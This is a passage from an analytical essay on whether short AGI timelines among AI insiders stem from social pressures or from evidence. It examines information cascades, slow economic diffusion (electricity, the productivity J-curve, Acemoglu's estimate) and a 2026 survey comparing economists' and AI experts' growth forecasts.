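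AI circles differ from the model in several ways, most of which make a lasting mistake less likely. People in the model see only one another's choices, while AI researchers publish their reasons at length, so those who come later can examine the earlier evidence and correct an early mistake. The model also allows only two answers. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a result by the economist In Ho Lee that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range. A forecaster with contrary evidence can say 2034 instead of 2031, and others can learn from the difference. Cascades are more likely with all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to join a lab or fund a start-up.

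Cascades are also fragile, because everyone in a cascade knows that it rests on the evidence of one or two people. A single piece of public evidence can break it. When each person's private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, a cascade ends up correct 81 per cent of the time. If public information also arrives at random, on average ten times per thousand decisions, the figure rises to 98 per cent. New models and test results come out constantly, so a mistaken cascade about what next year's models can do should not last long. A mistake about when AGI will arrive, or how it would affect employment, could last much longer because less of the news bears on it directly.

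### Money, status and belonging

People also have reasons to believe in short timelines whether or not they are correct. Founders who say AI will do most office work within three years have more to offer investors than founders who say thirty. Short timelines also let a lab tell recruits that this is their last chance to influence the outcome. Employees who have moved cities and given up other careers to work on AI would find it painful to conclude that they were decades early.

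The most detailed recent account of these pressures comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who goes to the industry's parties and conferences and interviews lab researchers off the record. In a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in June 2026, she says that some researchers build AI despite its dangers because they are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, some because they think someone will build it anyway, and some because they want to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" forms. The phrase reflects a fear that people who have no wealth or position when AI takes over most work will never acquire them.

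Sun asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said that they had no idea and that few jobs might be left. She describes a "quiet consensus" that AI will displace workers on a massive scale within a few years. This matters because the prediction is about the economy, which lab work gives researchers little advantage in forecasting. But Sun attributes the view to the vast majority of people she knows in the industry, much like Schmidt's "everyone I know, anyway". She also doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and nobody else can check the interviews. The researchers may well be sincere, since they had little to gain by telling a journalist off the record that they were frightened.

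Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, used for people who would supposedly have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Companies gain prestige by sounding disruptive, and one advertises that it will replace all human labour. If she is right, people lose status for wanting to slow AI down, but not for saying that it is coming fast. Doomers and their opponents can argue about whether to build AGI while both assume it will arrive soon, which leaves someone who thinks AGI is forty years away with the least to contribute.

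Safety researchers have a good reason to focus on short timelines. One participant in the forum discussion *Broad timelines* argued that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, partly because they are riskier and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. The same person put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. A researcher can sensibly work full-time on a scenario they consider only 25 per cent likely. Colleagues who see the work but don't know the estimate may conclude that the researcher is nearly certain, and a group of such researchers would seem much more confident than it is.

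Critics also point to dates that keep moving. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and that a year and eight months later he still put it two to three years away. The commenter compared this with Elon Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars. A forecast that keeps moving back is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, with even odds that it arrives within two and a half years. After 20 months without AGI, he should still say two and a half years. By his own estimate, there was a 63 per cent chance that AGI wouldn't arrive in those 20 months, so the pattern would have to repeat many more times to be damning.

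A small set of interviews from Berkeley gives a sense of what social pressure feels like. In February 2023, a visitor to the city formally interviewed fewer than ten people, most of them involved in AI safety, and talked informally with about thirty. The visitor turned the experiences of around ten of them into short anonymous stories, which the interviewees checked. One young researcher avoided asking stupid questions because he feared that potential mentors would dismiss him. Another had built his picture of AI on the field's early writings and found it hard to rethink. Most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he feared they would drift away if he left. A third had just arrived and felt he had finally come home to people who took the end of the world seriously.

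Each of these feelings could keep evidence from reaching the group. Someone may be too embarrassed to ask the question that would expose a weak assumption. But the interviews are poor evidence about timelines in particular. The visitor picked some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, and filled gaps with guesses. The opinions that people said they held back included doubts about the movement's leaders, its habits and its vision of a transhumanist future. People might hide a belief in late AGI for the same reasons, but that is an extrapolation. Some interviewees had also withdrawn or softened their statements by the time the stories appeared.

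Not all the incentives favor early dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may also expect to lose her profession, and some insiders expect much worse. Wishful thinking would lead such a person to predict a later date. As the previous section described, some insiders have also given up money to warn about AI, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect their income.

### Do the people who build AI doubt it more?

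The sociology of technology offers a reason to expect the opposite of insider overconfidence. Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) discusses a pattern that he and others had found. The people who make a technology have many doubts about it, because they know how the results came about and what went wrong on the way. People who are committed to the technology but only use it have the fewest doubts. Outsiders who distrust it, or who favour a rival, have many. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the committed users sit at the bottom of a trough.

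If AI followed this pattern, the researchers who train models would be less certain than the investors and founders who build on them. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this idea, but their evidence is indirect, because they mainly compared researchers with the public and did not ask how confidence varied with distance from the technology. The differences between sectors are small and inconsistent. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in other sectors to say hype was their greatest worry (7 per cent against 4 per cent), which fits the trough. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which could reflect either better knowledge or greater commitment.

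It may not be possible to say where lab staff belong on the curve. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found it difficult to separate the producers of knowledge from its users. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see what was wrong with their own models. Separating the two groups is even harder at an AI lab, where an engineer may train a model, rely on it to write code and own shares in the company. She knows the model's faults from building it, but she also has a committed user's reasons to overlook them.

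The trough also concerns trust in a technology as it stands, while timelines depend on what people expect of later versions. An engineer could know every fault in the current model and still be sure that the next two versions will remove them.

### Vivid stories

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way a belief can spread. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. When a claim gets attention, examples come to mind more easily, so more people find the claim plausible and repeat it, which brings it more attention. Others go along with it to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade, and they called activists and others who deliberately set one off "availability entrepreneurs". One of their cases was the alarm over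 toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State in the late 1970s.

AI has plenty of material for an availability cascade, including steep charts, detailed scenarios and resignation letters that millions of people read. Sun also describes a sudden change of mood that resembles one. When she visited Washington in February 2026, policymakers still thought of AI systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that recombine text without understanding it. By her next trip, in March, they were scrambling for ideas because their constituents were worried. They could have reacted this way without learning anything new about AI. Voters' worry is a good reason for a politician to act, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

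The attention an idea gets can differ widely from its standing among researchers. Only 3 per cent of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, although it was prominent in the media and policy. The other 97 per cent didn't necessarily think the risk negligible, since a researcher who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance might still have worried more about misinformation, which was already happening. The answers also date from 2024, before most of the progress described in the previous section.

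Vivid examples can also make people too sceptical. The failures of cryptocurrency are easy to remember, and Sun thinks they have left journalists with something like trauma. When she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing.

### Shared evidence and other people's bubbles

The most important objection to the social explanation is that people often agree because they have seen the same evidence, as astronomers do about the date of the next eclipse. AI researchers have all seen models go from struggling with a paragraph to writing most of a company's code. Researchers far from the labs also moved towards earlier dates in 2023, and several outsiders did so again this autumn after METR reported from inside Anthropic.

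It is reasonable for people who see the same evidence to agree, but their agreement doesn't make the evidence stronger. If a hundred people shorten their timelines because of METR's chart, they are all relying on the same evidence. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of other work, all hundred will be wrong for the same reason. Someone who already knows the chart should therefore learn very little from hearing that another colleague finds it persuasive.

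It is also a fallacy to reject a belief because of where it came from. The case for short timelines may be sound even if someone first heard it at a party from a person trying to recruit her. Its history hardly matters if she can check the argument herself, but it matters a great deal to people who can't and must rely on how many experts agree. Selection, deference and status give those people reason to put less weight on the experts' agreement, but not to think that AGI is far away.

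Social dynamics may also shape the views of people outside the labs. Academics may gain respect by sounding moderate, and some have spent their careers on approaches that the labs abandoned. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Selection could have shaped that result as easily as it shaped the opposite view in San Francisco. Economists have mostly studied technologies that took decades to spread, and their colleagues are unlikely to punish them for predicting that AI will spread as slowly.

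Skill at forecasting doesn't protect people from sharing a blind spot either. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that they lacked expertise in AI, and that their predictions about the growth of computing power used in training had already proved wrong. Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, had engaged much more deeply with AI, and in 2023 it estimated about a 28 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. Its members may have seen something the superforecasters missed, but they may also have spent more time with people who expected AGI soon.

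## The case that adoption sets the pace even when capability forecasts are right

Insiders could correctly forecast what AI will be able to do and still expect its economic effects decades too early. In February 2026 Sam Altman said that the diffusion of AI looked "surprisingly slow". Slow diffusion has a precedent in electricity, which had been on sale for about forty years before it did much for factory productivity.

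### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI's effects to be enormous but to take decades. They offer this as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

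*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and professional habits adapt. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan gave people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early use, and extreme personalisation as an example of adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention in a lab does not make regulators work faster.

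Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the pace of those effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) told readers who had adopted their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that they had probably misunderstood that view.

Some of the delay comes from safety. AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis often fail when hospitals use them on real patients, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations, as Prospect magazine recounts. More of it comes from institutions. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems this causes. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up steps that weren't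 causing delays, because earlier software had already made them quick. In law, competition can cancel out the gains, since a case ends no sooner if both sides' lawyers draft twice as many filings.

They also dispute that AI is spreading unusually fast. A company can now give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but adoption depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. These figures are already dated, and a later section covers the current ones.

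Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a reason why AI adoption feels faster than it is. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to wait for computer prices to fall, and meanwhile they practised at work or at a friend's house. With AI, people must decide at once whether to use each new feature, and they keep hearing that they will fall behind if they don't. They usually decide against it. People near the labs hear about more new features than anyone else, so they probably feel this pressure most.

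Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) applies the argument to programming, where AI is most capable and few regulations slow it down. It describes much knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and answering for it when it breaks. AI has compressed the middle layer. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan estimated that each layer is about a third of the work. On that estimate, if code were free and instant, an engineer could finish the same project in two-thirds of the time, so output per engineer would rise by half. If demand for software also rose by half, every engineer would still be employed.

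Mounk, a political scientist, doubted that the outer layers would hold. He said existing companies may need a person to blame for an outage, but new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and need far fewer people to make decisions. The history of electricity partly supports his objection.

### Factories before and after the electric motor

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in London and New York by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet the economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. David joked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics!" He was adapting the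 economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers.

The delay arose because factories had been laid out for steam power. One large engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to machines on several floors. Machines stood where the belts could reach them, even if that meant moving half-finished goods up and down the building. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor gained little because they kept the shafts, belts and layout.

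The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, in a lighter, single-story building, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the jump in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War and traces it to these new factories, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s.

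A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its meetings and approvals the same resembles the factory owner who only swapped engines. If the comparison holds, new firms should benefit first, as Mounk suggested, because they have no old processes to replace.

The parallel has limits, and David (1989) himself warned against taking it too literally. AI reaches an office through computers that are already there. It may also help a firm redesign its work, whereas a motor could not help design the new factory. Slow reorganisation was also not the only cause of the delay with electricity, because the early technology was worse and electricity became much cheaper in those decades.

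### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can even make a technology look harmful at first. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms adopting a major technology must also invest in training, new procedures and redesigned products. National accounts mostly don't count this spending as investment, although the firm benefits from it for years.

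A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Statisticians still count 100 employees but only 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent while the firm builds something valuable. Two years later the ten return to their old jobs and the improved firm makes 120 units, so measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. The statistics understate productivity during the redesign because they leave out the value of that work, and overstate it afterwards because they attribute the redesign's contribution to the workers. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

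Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the hidden investment from share prices, which suggested that investors valued a firm's computers and software at far more than the firm had paid for them. When they included the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, they found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

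The J-curve explains how weak productivity figures could accompany real progress, but it can't show that progress is happening. A firm that spends two years on a useless AI project also loses output, and its statistics look the same as a successful firm's until the gains fail to arrive. Share prices don't settle the question either, because using them to estimate hidden investment assumes that investors have valued it correctly. If AI shares are overpriced, the estimate would include valuable reorganisation that never took place.

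### Acemoglu's calculation

How much could AI add if adoption stays limited? Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, published the standard estimate in 2024. The journal version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain to the whole economy depends on how much of the economy AI affects and how much it saves there:

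TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

He built each number from two others. One study suggested that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, measured by its value. Another found that firms could profitably automate only 23 per cent of such tasks within about ten years. Multiplying them gives 4.6 per cent of GDP. For the saving, he averaged two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, and got 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 per cent. The result is

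0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to about 0.53 per cent, because the experiments had used tasks that are unusually easy to learn.

An insider would object to nearly every input. The experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to adapt a system to one narrow task, while a language model can do thousands of tasks without being adapted. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

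| Assumptions | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms automate 80% of exposed tasks | 16% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| AI saves 80% of labour costs | 4.6% | 43% | 2% |
| AI can do half of all work and saves 80% of labour costs, but firms automate only 23% of that work | 11.5% | 43% | 5% |
| The same, but firms automate all of it | 50% | 43% | 21% |

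The last two rows use the same capability assumptions, so the difference between 5 and 21 per cent comes from adoption alone. An insider could therefore be right about the technology and still overstate the gain fourfold. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, so the bottom row is rough. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used the same framework with newer studies and a wider range of occupations, and projected a gain of about 1.5 per cent by 2035, which is more than twice Acemoglu's figure but still small.

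Even 21 per cent over a decade is about 2 per cent a year, far below the 30 per cent annual growth that Barnett considered in the Epoch podcast. No plausible pair of inputs produces growth that fast, because cutting the cost of existing work gives a one-time gain. Growth that keeps accelerating needs a different mechanism, such as AI that speeds up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for dismissing this possibility in a sentence. It argues that even a modest change, such as more fields making discoveries with computing-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. If TFP would otherwise have grown by 0.8 per cent a year, doubling that rate would add about 8 per cent over ten years, roughly twelve times Acemoglu's estimate.

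So an insider who disagrees with Acemoglu should say which number is wrong. Experience with the latest models is a good reason to raise the cost saving, but a much weaker reason to raise the 23 per cent, which depends on what customers will do. Someone who expects explosive growth is making a claim about research, which the formula leaves out, so arguing over the formula's inputs won't settle much.

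### An AI that could take over a whole job

Insiders have a reply to the electricity comparison. Owners had to rebuild their factories because a motor was only a component, but an AI able to act as a remote worker would join the company's chat, open its files, ask questions and learn the job. Firms already hire remote workers without redesigning anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected such "drop-in" workers to arrive before firms had finished integrating weaker systems, so the economic effect could come suddenly. If he is right, slow adoption today is poor evidence about what happens later.

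Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of this than their reputation suggests. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement, published in Asterisk, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Kokotajlo was the lead author and the other two were co-authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" roughly as AI systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually until strong AGI exists, though Kokotajlo's side expects it to start becoming less normal somewhat before then. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

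They also agree that early 2029 will probably still look much like 2025, with people doing most jobs. Kokotajlo's side concedes less here than it seems, because the three had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, so they only barely expected it to miss 2029.

They still disagree about how anyone would build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the dispute, contrasts this with the *AI 2027* picture, in which AI becomes powerful inside the lab before it is deployed. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests that a lab can take a shortcut by paying people to record themselves doing a job, then training the next model on the recordings. This might work well for filling in tax returns, but it is harder to see how it would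 teach a model to run a ten-year drug trial, where the useful feedback arrives at the end.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects self-improvement to overwhelm such limits. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make today's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that an AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, and would then probably be wrong "wholesale". They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it. That claim looks weaker since METR's report from inside Anthropic, although people were still directing the work there.

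The remote-worker argument has a gap, because a human contractor can hold a licence, sign a contract and be sued, while an AI worker with the same skills can't under current law. A firm could hire one person to answer for the work of fifty AI workers, which would still change the economy a great deal. Whether one person could responsibly check that much work depends on how often the AI makes mistakes.

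In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said he expected AI to spread through the economy much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He described model capabilities and their adoption as two fast exponentials, with adoption following behind. He said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, but that even eager large companies had to take a new tool through legal and security reviews and then persuade their own staff to use it.

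Amodei's caution also affects how much computing power Anthropic buys. The company must order that capacity long before it knows how much of it customers will pay for, and Amodei said that if it counted on a trillion dollars of revenue and the growth came a year late, it could go bankrupt. He therefore bought less than his view of the technology alone would have justified. This is good evidence that he really distinguishes the date of a capability from the date of its economic effect.

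### Does slow adoption count against the capability?

Patel had called the idea of a diffusion lag "cope" in a December 2025 essay, two months before that interview. He meant that it was an excuse for not admitting that the models lack important abilities. He argued that if an AI were like a person on a server, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. It could read all of a company's documents in minutes. Hiring a person is risky, but a firm that had found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the labs earn a tiny fraction of that. Patel concluded that the models can't yet do most knowledge work.

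He thinks the main thing AI models lack is the ability to learn on the job. By mid-2025 he had spent about a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his podcast. The models did many of the tasks passably on the first attempt, but they didn't improve with feedback, as a new employee would over six months. Tests on single tasks would miss this weakness.

Patel's reading is a serious problem for insiders because they can use "diffusion lag" to excuse a failed forecast indefinitely. Mounk recalls someone, now famous in Silicon Valley, pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Nobody blames slow diffusion for that failed forecast, because the robots never existed. The excuse is easier to make for office work. A forecaster who said in 2024 that AI would replace most office workers by 2027 can point to AI's excellent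 test scores and blame customers for adopting it slowly.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence fits Patel's reading too. A sepsis tool that fails on real patients lacks an ability, however well it scored in development. None of the joint statement's signatories would be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. That would be an even clearer example, because booking a flight requires no new laws, retraining or redesigned factory, so the failure could only be one of capability. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan had said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

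But Patel goes too far if he means that capable AI would meet almost no delay. The legal and security reviews Amodei describes delay good products as well as bad ones. Missing abilities and outside barriers probably both slow adoption, in proportions that differ by industry. Software has few outside barriers, so missing abilities should explain more of the delay there than in medicine. OpenAI's own agents also suggest this, because the company had every reason to use them, but by Naam's calculation they were dependable only on very short tasks.

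The two readings predict different results when customers can switch to AI with almost no difficulty. Many firms already buy translation, design and programming one project at a time from freelancers they never meet. A researcher could give these firms work done by AI and by people, without saying which was which, and have both make the corrections and changes that clients usually request. If the firms were equally satisfied with the AI's work but kept hiring people at a higher price for years, the delay would come from adoption. If they kept rejecting the AI's work, the models would still lack some ability the job requires, even if they had passed every benchmark.

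Companies founded around AI offer a less controlled version of the same test. If they matched established rivals with a tenth of the staff and took their customers, the rivals' habits would explain the slow start. If they hired nearly as many people, Patel would say the models weren't good enough, while Narayanan would say customers still wanted a person to answer for the work. The blind comparison could distinguish between those explanations, because clients who don't know who did a job can only judge the result.

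## Whether insiders and outsiders forecast different futures

If insiders are in a bubble, their forecasts should differ from those of informed people outside it. In a survey published in March 2026, AI specialists and economists had almost the same expectations of how capable AI would be by 2030. They differed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy by mid-century, and early access to models does little to help insiders answer that question.

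*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Nearly all the economists worked on AI, growth or technological change. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took people about eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

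### Separating AI from the economy

Someone who predicts ordinary growth may doubt that AI will improve much, or may expect it to improve enormously without changing growth. To tell these views apart, Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
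- **Moderate.** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, writes a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates the contract for it. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

An ability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents also read in the instructions that the scenarios described capability and that real use might lag. They gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes, first taking everything into account (an "unconditional" forecast) and then assuming each scenario in turn.

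The average probabilities were close. "AI experts" here means the company employees and policy researchers together, because Karger and colleagues combine them in most of their results.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

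Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 per cent chance, and AI experts gave it 62 per cent. The public thought rapid progress was more likely than the AI experts did.

None of these groups shares the San Francisco consensus. Even odds of reaching a milestone within three years imply about a 69 per cent chance within five, if the chance each year stays the same until it is reached. The median AI expert gave the rapid scenario a 15 per cent chance with about five years to go, even though that scenario falls well short of superintelligence.

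Under the same assumption, the survey's 15 per cent chance within five years implies a 50 per cent chance by about 2047, and the median economist's 10 per cent implies a 50 per cent chance by about 2059. The first date matches the one from the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier, but this is partly luck, because the milestones differ. Anyone who expects progress to speed up could also give a low probability for 2030 and still have a much earlier median than 2047.

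These forecasts also differ somewhat from AGI timelines. The rapid scenario includes excellent robots, and the respondents who departed from its wording most often imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Someone who expected AI to match people at all office work by 2030 could reasonably have favoured the moderate scenario. But the question was which scenario a panel of experts would judge the closest match, so a world that fell somewhat short of the rapid description could still have counted as rapid.

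### A second survey a few months later

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its members considered rapid progress more likely. The table shows medians, which for most groups are lower than the averages above.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress, main survey | Chance of rapid progress, LEAP |
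|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | not included | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

Karger and colleagues suggest that expectations may have been speeding up, because the main survey began four months before the LEAP survey. If so, economists moved at least as far as AI experts, as one would expect if both were responding to public evidence. But LEAP recruited different people, so the different sample may explain the change. On the constant-chance assumption, the LEAP figure for AI experts implies even odds by about 2039, eight years earlier than the main survey. The date is a poor basis for precise claims about what "the experts" believe, because it can move that much within a few months or between two reasonable samples.

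LEAP economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the main survey's respondents did, but their growth forecasts were similar. Their median forecast for annual growth in the years to 2030 was 2.5 per cent, the same as in the main survey. Under rapid progress it was 3.0 per cent, slightly below the main survey's 3.3.

### Higher growth, and less of it for workers

The main survey's groups agreed about growth up to 2030 and drifted apart after that. These are median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

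| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The gap between economists and AI experts in the last column would be large if it lasted, because an economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year doubles in 20 years and one growing at 5.3 per cent doubles in a little over 13. The gap is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent intervals for the two medians overlap, running from 3.0 to 4.0 per cent for economists and from 3.5 to 7.0 for AI experts. The public's median of 4.5 per cent lies between the two groups' medians. Economists could be the unusual group here, and I don't see how the survey alone could show which group is distorted.

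Even the economists expected AI to make some difference. Their forecast of 2.5 per cent for the late 2020s was higher than eight of nine forecasts from government agencies and private firms, most of which were close to 2 per cent. They also expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.5 per cent a year by mid-century, up from about 1 per cent in 2025. That increase is roughly the size of the boost from information technology in the late 1990s.

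Their written reasons begin with the slow diffusion described in the previous section. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also lists ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several respondents pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 wrote more about scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh such obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in a world that had changed so much. The argument over Acemoglu's estimate also depended on whether AI will speed up discovery.

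AI experts were gloomier than economists about who would benefit. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median AI expert forecast:

- unemployment of 8 per cent, compared with the economists' 6
- a labour share (the part of economic output that goes to workers) of 40 per cent, compared with 45, down from about 55 in 2025
- a median household income of $95,000 after inflation, compared with $100,000, up from about $81,000 in 2023.

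Compared with economists, they therefore expected the economy to grow faster but the typical household to end up slightly poorer. This forecast fits poorly with the idea that insiders are simply promoting their product.

It is also far milder than what Jasmine Sun heard from lab researchers, most of whom told her that few jobs might be left. In the survey, the median AI expert thought that 54 per cent of adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly, compared with about 62 per cent now. The economists' figure was 55 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 44 per cent or less, so the frightened view is a minority opinion in the sample.

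The survey's website displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which may have brought everyone's forecasts closer together. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have stayed too close to that data. Someone who sees decades of growth at 2 or 3 per cent may hesitate to forecast 15 per cent. A conversation at a party has the opposite problem, because nobody has to look at the historical figures.

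### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

In 2025 Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters would mostly agree about the economic effects if they agreed on how good AI would become. If he is right, better evidence about capability should bring most of the forecasts together. Karger and colleagues tested the claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

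Their method, applied here to economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, divides up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average.

1. Each economist gives a best guess and a low and a high figure, such that growth has a 10 per cent chance of being below the low one and a 10 per cent chance of being above the high one. They do this once unconditionally and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers fit a bell curve to each set of figures.
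2. An economist's unconditional curve should be a weighted mixture of the rapid case and everything else. Knowing the whole mixture, the rapid part and its weight, the researchers work out the remainder, which covers the slow and moderate scenarios together.
3. They pool the curves. In effect they pick a scenario at random according to its probability, then pick an economist, and then draw a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario. Repeated many times, this gives a spread of outcomes with a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points, and so a variance of 2.23.
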